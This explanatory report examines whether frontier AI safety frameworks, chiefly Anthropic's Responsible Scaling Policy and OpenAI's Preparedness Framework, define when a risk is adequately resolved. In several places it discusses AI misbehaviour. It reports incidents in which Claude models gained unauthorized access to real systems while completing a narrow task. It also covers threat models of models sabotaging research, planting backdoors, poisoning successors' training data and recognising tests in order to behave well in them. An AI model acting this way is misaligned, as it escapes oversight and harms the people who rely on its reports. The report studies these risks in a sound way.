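# Do frontier safety frameworks say when a risk counts as adequately resolved?

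## What would it mean for a safety framework to say that a risk is resolved?

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for managing severe risks from its most capable AI models. Typical risks are a model helping someone build a biological weapon, or an automated cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

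The policies began as voluntary promises, and lawmakers have since built on them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes them as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The policies also change quickly. METR's index, *Published company policies*, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from v1.0 in September 2023 to v3.4, and four of them appeared between February and May 2026. Any account of what a framework requires therefore applies only to a specific version and date.

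### The parts of a framework

A company usually starts with a threat model, a plausible path from a model's capability to large-scale harm. The paths METR found most often were biological weapons assistance, cyberattacks, and automated AI research that speeds up AI development. The company then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the path would become feasible. For biological weapons, this might be the ability to guide someone with undergraduate science training through making a known pathogen.

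Evaluations test whether a model has reached the threshold. Evaluators may ask the model expert-level questions, or compare how far novices get with and without its help. They have to draw out the model's full ability, since a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. If the model reaches the threshold, the company applies safeguards. It can monitor use, limit access, train the model to refuse certain requests, or protect the model's weights (its numerical parameters), which a thief could use to run the model without the other restrictions. Someone at the company then decides whether to continue training the model, use it internally or release it.

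Ordinary risk management follows a similar sequence but has an extra step at the start. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes an organization first setting acceptance criteria, the rules for deciding that the remaining risk is low enough. The organization then compares its estimate of the risk with those criteria, adds safeguards if the risk is too high, and estimates again. It repeats this until the risk meets the criteria, which define the end of the process, or until it gives up and halts or recalls the product.

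### Where the frameworks came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea in 2023 in consultation with several parties. Anthropic (2023) published the first policy on September 19 and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. The policy's structure was based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous organisms, with stricter requirements at each higher level. A week later, METR published the general proposal in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR asked each developer to state five things: the dangerous capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe, the protections it needs, how it will test, how it will respond if capabilities exceed what its protections can handle, and how others can hold it to account.

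METR's proposed response was to pause "until protective measures are sufficiently improved". The proposal gives best guesses at what "sufficiently" might mean for particular dangers. For example, a model that could help with bioweapons would need restrictions that stop users from getting such help "with very high reliability", and security strong enough for the developer to be confident that nobody malicious could steal the weights. But the proposal gives no general test and doesn't quantify "very high".

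The idea became an international commitment in May 2024, when the UK and South Korean governments announced sixteen signatory companies at a summit in Seoul. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve of the twenty had published a framework. The policy archive AGORA reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories promise to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They will develop and deploy further only "if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds", and in the extreme will not develop or deploy a model at all. They also promise to explain how they chose the thresholds, and according to the text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached one.

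This is the closest thing the industry has to a shared rule on when to proceed. It is voluntary, and the companies themselves make the assessment. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

### Inherent, residual and marginal risk

A company that calls a risk acceptable might be referring to inherent, residual or marginal risk. Inherent risk is the risk a model would pose without safeguards. Residual risk, which the Seoul text refers to, is what remains once the safeguards are in place. Marginal risk is what one company's model adds to the risk that other available models already pose.

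An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose that if a company released a model without safeguards, the chance of someone using it for an attack that kills at least 1,000 people would be 200 in 100,000 per year. This is the inherent risk. The company adds filters and monitoring that would stop nine in ten of these attacks, which leaves a residual risk of 20 in 100,000. If the attacker would have succeeded anyway with a rival's model in three quarters of the remaining cases, the marginal risk is 5 in 100,000.

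Suppose the company's limit is 10 in 100,000. With the same safeguards, the company can release the model if the limit applies to marginal risk, but not if it applies to residual risk.

Marginal risk also depends on what the company compares its model with. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, and the company's own previous model. If the baseline is a world without modern AI, in which none of these attackers could have succeeded, the marginal risk in the example goes back up to 20 in 100,000. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' policies and notes that developers do not consistently specify whether their baseline includes existing AI models.

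### Two rules and three decisions

A framework needs a rule for when safeguards are required and a separate rule for when they suffice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them using two terms from risk management. Key risk indicators are measurable proxies for the level of danger, and key control indicators are measurable proxies for how well the safeguards work. When a risk indicator reaches its threshold, the corresponding control indicator must reach its own threshold.

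Assessing a model's capabilities and assessing its safeguards require different tests. Evaluators want a model's refusals and filters disabled when they test whether it can guide a novice through making a pathogen, but they have to turn those safeguards on and attack them to find out whether they are good enough. A company could do the capability test very well and still not know when to stop improving its filters.

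The Seoul wording allows companies to define thresholds by model capability, but it also requires residual risk to stay below those thresholds. Monitoring and access limits do not make a model less capable, so once a model has crossed a capability threshold, a company with no other threshold has nothing to measure the residual risk against. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) counts capability thresholds as a type of acceptance criterion, because a model may go ahead if it is below the threshold, or if it is above and has "adequate safety measures". This criterion settles whether a model below the threshold may go ahead, but for a model above it, the decision depends on what counts as "adequate".

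Few companies had put numbers on either rule when Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks, before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Eight of the twelve scored 10 percent or less on quantitative triggers. None scored higher than 10 percent on quantitative thresholds for safeguards against misuse, such as a cap of 1 percent on successful jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). Companies have since published fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found that these frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority.

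What counts as enough also depends on what the company is deciding. The familiar decision is whether to proceed, which covers internal use as well as public release. Companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that outsiders know far less about how companies decide to do this than about how they decide to release a system publicly.

The decision to keep a model available comes after release, when the evidence about its risk can change even though the model has not. Someone may find a jailbreak that works every time. Better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, can make the same model more useful to an attacker. A criterion for continuing would state which findings would require the company to restrict or withdraw the model.

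The decision to stand down, meaning to lift a pause or remove a safeguard, gets the least attention. METR found nine elements to be common in the frameworks. Two of these are conditions for halting deployment, which nine of the twelve policies had, and conditions for halting development, which eight had. None of the nine elements concerns starting again. If the original standard were precise, a pause would end when the company met it.

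Removing a safeguard is harder to judge, because a year without incidents could mean either that the danger was never there or that the safeguard worked. A company that wants to drop a filter might argue that it overestimated the inherent risk, that a newer safeguard does the same job and leaves the residual risk unchanged, or that rivals now offer the same capability unfiltered, which makes the marginal risk negligible. Each argument needs its own evidence, and a framework that allows for "reassessment" without further detail lets the company pick whichever is easiest to make.

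To say in advance when a risk will count as resolved, a company has to specify the decision, the kind of risk, the test that the risk must pass and who applies the test. Safety engineers call this person or body the risk owner. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that the risk owner either accepts the remaining risk or commits more resources to reducing it.

### Five forms of acceptance criterion

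The test itself can take at least five forms. The examples in the table are invented.

| Form | Example | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Required controls | "We release only with an input filter, identity checks and encrypted weights." | Whether each control exists and is running |
| Measured score | "The filter must block 99 percent of our 5,000 test attacks." | The result, given access to the model and the test |
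| Probability limit | "The yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people must stay below 1 in 10,000." | The estimate's method and assumptions, and whether it falls under the limit |
| Persuasive argument | "The safety team must convince a review panel that the model cannot evade monitoring." | The reasoning and evidence, if the company publishes them, and who sat on the panel |
| Comparison | "The model must give attackers no more help than the best model already on sale." | Both models' results on the same tests, and the choice of baseline |

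Required controls are the easiest to audit, but an audit of them provides the least information about danger, because a company can have every control on its list and still be open to an attack that none of them stops.

A measured score can differ greatly from the actual risk, even though it looks stricter. Suppose the filter in the table blocks 99 percent of real attacks too, and an attacker makes 200 attempts that succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. The score also doesn't measure whether one answer would be of any use to the attacker.

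Older industries often use probability limits. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues argue for setting such limits in advance because a company with a finished model has a strong incentive to find the remaining risk acceptable. But under a fixed limit, the company may be tempted to underestimate the risk instead, and nobody can check a one-in-10,000 estimate by waiting to see what happens. They conclude that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for a strict go/no-go rule, and recommend using risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds.

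Many industries require risks between an upper and a lower limit to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which means the operator must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it gains. In practice this is a persuasive criterion, since somebody has to be convinced that the difference is gross. A safety case is also persuasive. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The argument can include considerations that no single score captures, and it can use scores and probability estimates as evidence. But two competent panels might reach different verdicts on the same argument, and if the company publishes only the verdict, outsiders can't check the reasoning behind it.

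A comparative standard also has a precedent in European transport regulation, which has a principle that a new system should bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. Comparison appeals to AI companies partly because marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk, as GovAI notes. But an outsider who confirms that a new model is no riskier than its rivals has not learned whether the rivals are safe. If every company measures itself against the others, total risk can gradually rise while each company still meets its own criterion.

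## When does Anthropic's policy treat a risk as low enough to proceed?

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy matched each dangerous capability to a named set of safeguards, and the company promised not to release a model without the safeguards it needed. The newer policy describes the argument a developer should be able to make about each danger, but Anthropic doesn't promise that it will always be able to make that argument. The latest version in METR's index is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026.

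### AI Safety Levels

The older policy was built around AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In the first version, from 2023, a level described both a class of models and the safeguards they needed. Version 2.0, from October 2024, applied the term only to safeguards.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes the two levels the company has used in practice. Under ASL-2, the company trains a model to refuse harmful requests and gives people a channel for reporting vulnerabilities. ASL-3 adds classifiers, which are separate models that screen conversations as they happen, and controls against theft of the model's weights. Staff also vet any user who gets an exemption from the classifiers, pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, and search for jailbreaks already circulating.

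Version 2.2 of the policy was in force from May 2025 to February 2026. Before releasing a model, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that the model was far enough below each capability threshold. If it couldn't, the model had to meet the ASL-3 standards for deployment and security. The deployment standard required safeguards that were robust to persistent attempts at misuse, and a generally available model had to pass intensive red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards. The security standard required Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers who might try to steal the model's weights. If Anthropic couldn't meet the ASL-3 standards immediately, it promised to reduce the interim risk to "acceptable levels" with measures that gave the same assurance as ASL-3, or else to withdraw the model.

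"Acceptable" therefore meant "as good as ASL-3", and ASL-3 depended on somebody's judgment of what was robust. Earlier versions set more numerical requirements. Version 1.0 called for tests every three months and a margin wide enough that a tested model could be scaled up sixfold before reaching the danger level. A year later, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold margin because it lacked techniques for predicting capabilities that confidently. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months and dropped the margin.

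### Claude Opus 4 and the security footnote

Anthropic first used ASL-3 on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so as a precaution, because it could not clearly rule out that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model, and it had not established that Opus 4 could give such help. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released the same day, stayed at ASL-2. Outsiders knew which standard Anthropic was claiming to meet.

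Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before the release. The standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. Version 2.2, dated May 14, also excluded all other state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, so the company no longer had to show that it could stop a skilled employee from stealing the weights.

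Anthropic gives its reasons in the policy's changelog. The biological threat it had in mind involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak (one that works on almost any request) is more likely to cause than theft of the model's weights. Few employees could steal the weights, so insider theft adds little to the total risk. For automated AI research, the danger is a model sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

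This is a reasonable argument about likelihood, although an insider who did steal the weights would also get rid of every filter at once. The timing is harder to defend, because a company that writes its own standard can meet it by changing it, and Anthropic changed this one just before it first had to comply. The change was at least visible, since the old wording was specific enough for anyone comparing the two versions to see which attackers Anthropic had removed from the standard.

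In February 2026, Anthropic had similar doubts about Claude Opus 4.6. The threshold this time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain how it had mitigated the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic determined that the model had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on sabotage risk, as it had promised when it released the previous model, and so did much of what crossing the threshold would have required. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

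### What version 3 asks a developer to argue

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic says the old policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still uses the term AI Safety Level (ASL) for the protections on existing models, but considers fixed lists of controls too rigid for future ones. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that a particular kind of catastrophe won't become significantly more likely.

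The policy has four capability thresholds. The recommendations in the middle column do not bind Anthropic.

| Threshold | What a developer should argue | What Anthropic says about itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Known weapons:** a model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the product or steal the weights | Will keep protections at least as robust as ASL-3. Expects to meet the recommendation but gives no guarantee |
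| **Novel weapons:** a model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | The same, but for well-funded and well-staffed attackers | Will extend ASL-3-strength protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response. Doesn't say whether it expects to meet the recommendation |
| **Misalignment:** a widely trusted model with sensitive access could plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe | AI systems won't carry out such sabotage | Will describe its models, monitoring and the level of risk in its Risk Reports. Expects to meet the recommendation but gives no guarantee |
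| **Automated R&D:** a model can do or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams | Neither users (including those backed by leading states), nor company insiders, nor the models themselves will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Will pursue security research, log all critical AI development, test alignment and safeguards, and publish externally reviewed Risk Reports. Expects to lead the industry but gives no guarantee |

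Anthropic's commitment on known weapons is the firmest because it sets a minimum. The classifiers must remain at least as robust as the first ones the company used under ASL-3, and an outsider with access to both could in principle compare them. On misalignment, Anthropic mainly promises to describe the situation. Some of the plans for automated R&D come from a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents Anthropic calls public goals and "not hard commitments".

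The required argument gets harder to make as models improve. For misalignment, a developer can at first show that its models aren't capable of undetected sabotage. Once they are capable of it, the developer will probably need code review, restrictions on what models can access, monitoring, and evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive people. At the automated R&D threshold, AI systems might be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, so the developer also has to consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. It must then show that no insider, including its CEO, could misuse the models.

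For novel weapons and automated R&D, Anthropic expects a developer to need security roughly equal to SL4, but it doesn't promise to reach that level. SL4 is the fourth of five levels in a scale by the research organization RAND and is meant to withstand most operations by the most capable state hackers.

The policy does not define "strong" or "significantly", and Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. For now, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, decide.

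The policy gives numbers for only one threshold, automated R&D. Anthropic will consider a model to have crossed that threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. To explain doubling, Anthropic supposes that computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective scale grows ninefold. At double speed, two years of progress would happen in one, and effective scale would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). These numbers help determine when a developer has to make the strong argument, but not whether that argument has succeeded.

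Version 3.4 also clarified that Anthropic would not consider this threshold crossed if AI tools were making research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors were slowing it enough to keep the overall pace flat. Anthropic excludes this case because it wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement.

### The risk-benefit determination

Anthropic uses its Risk Reports, which it promises to publish every three to six months, to decide whether the risks are worth taking. For each threat, the company assesses the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It says whether it thinks its models have crossed the relevant threshold and, where applicable, whether it is meeting the standard it recommends to the industry. It then assesses the overall risk and explains whether, and why, it believes the benefits justify the risks. It must also explain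 how it decided to deploy models internally since the last report. If the argument for proceeding depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

The comparison with benefits is the closest thing version 3 has to an acceptance criterion, but it sets no upper limit on risk, so a large risk can be justified by a larger benefit. Industries that use ALARP generally also set a level of risk that is too high whatever the benefit. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify how to compare risks with benefits. Apart from some commitments that depend on competitors' behavior, it also doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop if the benefits turn out not to justify the risks.

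Anthropic's first determination, in the executive summary of the February report, was brief. It judged that risks were low for each threat and that its development and deployment passed "a societal cost-benefit test". It named one benefit, that continuing kept the company in a position to do useful things. Elsewhere the report discusses these, including especially beneficial uses of AI, making safety practices practical for other companies to adopt, and informing the world about AI. But almost any model that keeps Anthropic competitive would provide this benefit, so it gives little help in deciding whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

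The policy also has a rule for dropping a safeguard. If Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep to that description or report noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. So Anthropic can weaken a safeguard months before it publishes an explanation. It should still make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk.

### What the 2026 Risk Reports concluded

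Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and its second in August. It describes the reports as quantifying risk, but the headline ratings in February were phrases such as "very low but not negligible", and they don't give a probability for "very low". Anthropic is more precise about severity. For sabotage, it prioritizes scenarios in which a model would increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe by about 50 percent or more in relative terms.

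Anthropic doesn't define "low" or "very low" risk, which makes changes in its ratings hard to interpret. In June 2026, it corrected the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The summary had called the alignment risk "low", while a later section called it "very low", and Anthropic changed the summary to "very low". In August, it raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", but readers can't tell how much Anthropic thinks the risk has increased.

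In February, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low but not negligible". It argued that Claude Opus 4.6, the model it used most internally, had no dangerous and consistent goals of its own and couldn't deceive well enough to invalidate the tests. The company also relied on the model's limited ability to reason without leaving a visible record, and on internal monitoring. It then considered eight ways sabotage might happen, such as hiding backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of later models.

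The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, and makes eight main claims. One is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. The company supports this with its experience of earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, an examination of how it trained these particular models, and its alignment tests. Each of these alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion requires them to be fairly independent, which they might not be. If models have learned to recognize tests and behave well in them, both the alignment tests and much of the experience with earlier models would be misleading. Anthropic lists such test awareness among the argument's limitations.

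Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the models did have such misalignment, so the argument depends mostly on the models not having it.

Events that summer also showed that known misalignment could have effects outside the lab. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents, which Anthropic had reported on July 30, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models were running without cyber safeguards for an evaluation, and a misconfiguration gave them internet access. Anthropic blamed poor operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The incidents were not catastrophic, but they show that isolation, one of the measures meant to keep known misalignment from doing harm, can fail because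 of an ordinary mistake.

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D "very low" because it judged that Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate research fully. The model had already reached the top of most of the autonomy tests. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Their opinions are relevant evidence because they work with the model every day, but they also work for the company whose decision depended on the answer.

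A blog post on the second report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that Anthropic rated the risk "low" in August, but with noticeably less conviction than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as "less confident in this assessment" of Model 2 than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The company had no plans to release Model 2 externally. By then Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's products, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic said this had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

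**Known chemical and biological weapons.** In February, Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.6 had high levels of knowledge in biology and chemistry, but rated the risk "very low but not negligible". The ASL-3 safeguards, with their real-time classifiers, were central to its case. In August, it disclosed that the classifiers had not been running on about 133 million conversations with contractors. According to the blog post on the report, the gap lasted eleven months before anyone at Anthropic noticed, and the company revised its earlier risk rating, but to no higher than "low".

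Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, and the gap doesn't mean that any of them sought help with a weapon. But Anthropic was wrong about whether a classifier was switched on, which is about the easiest thing to check in a safety argument, in a report that its CEO had to approve. It could have made the same error under version 2.2, but version 3 required it to look back at its safeguards and publish what it found, which is how outsiders learned about the gap.

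In February, Anthropic gave the threat of new chemical or biological weapons its highest rating, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". It judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced teams produce such weapons. Version 3.3 of the policy changed the threshold in May. The Next Web reports that the threshold previously covered AI that could "significantly help" such teams and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In August, Anthropic said that its models may significantly increase relevant attackers' abilities but do not meet the new threshold.

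Under the old wording, they might have. Anthropic said it made the change to follow the threat more closely, and helping a team of experts really differs from replacing one of them. Still, Anthropic raised the threshold in the same six months that the capability increased. Version 3 allows this, as version 2.1 had allowed Anthropic to change the security footnote. The Next Web reports that Anthropic also loosened the biology safeguards on a public model during 2026.

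Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI and often criticizes Anthropic, had expected little from the reports. After the August edition, he wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that his skepticism had been wrong, because Anthropic had disclosed a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. He saw the report as moderately good news, provided the company wasn't leaving out the worst.

### What would end the 2026 pauses?

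In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that risk prevention needed time to catch up with capabilities. On November 30, he said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to at least January, and limited the internal use of another model while it improved its monitoring.

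*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents Anthropic's actions as voluntary first steps toward legislation Amodei would like to see. They were not a response to a threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy allows such pauses, and Anthropic added a sentence to version 3.1 to make this clear. But because no rule triggered the pauses, no rule determines when they end, and the only conditions for ending them are the ones Amodei chose to give.

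Ending the release pause depends on better misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that they were not yet at "the standard that we believe more capable models require". Amodei doesn't say what that standard is. It is presumably higher than the minimum in version 3.4, which only requires classifiers as robust as the original ones. If so, the one fixed safeguard requirement in the policy didn't determine whether Anthropic could release these models.

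*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that Anthropic delayed pretraining because it first wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. According to Johnson, Amodei might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Training will therefore start in January unless Anthropic decides otherwise, and Amodei names no test that the company has to pass first.

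In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a program for cybersecurity professionals because of the model's hacking abilities. In June, it released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos model for the general public. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) quotes Dianne Na Penn, the company's head of product management for research, as saying that the release was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". Anthropic provided evidence in a system card published with the release, but it hadn't said in April how much evidence would be enough.

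The lack of a test also makes it hard to know how much the pauses matter. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that somebody would blow the whistle. Some of the company's other actions take resources and are harder to explain as scheduling. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

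Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, largely because other research continues in the meantime. He thought this was a slight underestimate. He was more positive about Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. If the company kept this up throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, he expected it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Anyone with access to the dates can check when the waiting period ends, but the model doesn't have to be shown safe by then.

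### Critics of the dropped commitment

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to hold back a model that lacked adequate safeguards, regardless of what its competitors were doing. Version 3 dropped this commitment, which critics have treated as the most important change. In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. The organizers cited the dropped commitment as one reason.

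Anthropic replies that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its remaining commitments don't cover. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop".

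RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrated the reasoning with numbers. If AI has about an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic develops it quickly, and 60 percent when someone else does, then Anthropic stopping on its own makes a good outcome less likely. This argument holds only if those are the only two options. Lifland would have the US pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if the negotiations failed. He also doubts that anyone is a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. If he is right, 80 percent is too optimistic, and Anthropic has less reason to continue.

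Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the standard itself in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei defends Anthropic's position at the frontier as part of a "race to the top", in which its safety practices put pressure on other companies to adopt them. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's idea of the top is "still woefully inadequate", so other companies could copy it and still not be safe. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but he is concerned about much more capable models. He thinks Amodei asserts, without argument, that careful work can make the risks from those models very small.

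The late-2026 pauses partly support each side. Anthropic delayed its own models in the middle of a race, when no rule required it to, so it was still willing to pause after dropping the commitment. But the delay it chose was about six weeks, short enough for it to tolerate. The old commitment would have mattered most if safeguards had taken much longer than that and a rival had been about to overtake Anthropic. Anthropic now addresses that case with Amodei's statement that it would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely, but it hasn't said what evidence would change its mind.

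## What does OpenAI mean by a risk being "sufficiently minimized"?

OpenAI still has the kind of rule that Anthropic dropped in 2026. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI won't release a model with certain dangerous capabilities until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For the most dangerous capabilities, the safeguards must also do this during development. "Minimize" alone would mean reducing the risk as far as possible, but "sufficiently" implies that OpenAI may stop earlier, and the framework has no rule for where to stop.

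This is version 2 of the framework, dated April 15, 2025. In May 2026, when announcing a separate document on its legal obligations, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. That September, OpenAI applied the framework to GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the highest capability level, for which the framework contained no safeguard standard.

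### High and Critical capability

OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm and sets two thresholds for each. A capability reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent".

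| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | The model automates entire operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
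| AI self-improvement | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model that reaches the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity needs security controls against theft, and safeguards against misuse before release. If it reaches High in cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against its own misbehavior before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. In self-improvement, a model that reaches High needs only security controls.

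OpenAI had not worked out what a Critical model would need, so the framework sets an interim rule. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

The definition of severe harm covers how bad an outcome must be, but not how likely it can remain. A 1 in 100 and a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills thousands of people are both risks of severe harm, and the framework doesn't specify which OpenAI would accept.

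### How OpenAI judges its safeguards

OpenAI's staff identify the plausible ways that a planned deployment could lead to severe harm, then find safeguards that would address each one. For each safeguard, they pick a way to measure how well it works and an "efficacy threshold", the result it has to reach.

Suppose the danger is a novice using a jailbreak to get instructions for making a pathogen. The safeguard might be a classifier that blocks such answers, the measure might be the share of expert attacks it stops, and the efficacy threshold might be 99 percent. The framework gives many examples of dangers, safeguards and measures, but no efficacy thresholds. For example, one suggested measure is how long OpenAI takes to patch a newly discovered jailbreak, but the framework sets no time limit.

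OpenAI calls the safeguards in its appendix "illustrative", explaining that many of the techniques need further research and that the examples aren't a definitive list of what it will use in a particular launch. This is a good reason not to commit to particular techniques, since a better filter might be developed, but a weaker reason for leaving out thresholds, because a company can fix a target while staying flexible about how to reach it. OpenAI could reply that the right target depends on the launch, and that a filter for vetted scientists can be looser than one for anonymous users, but it could then publish the thresholds with each launch.

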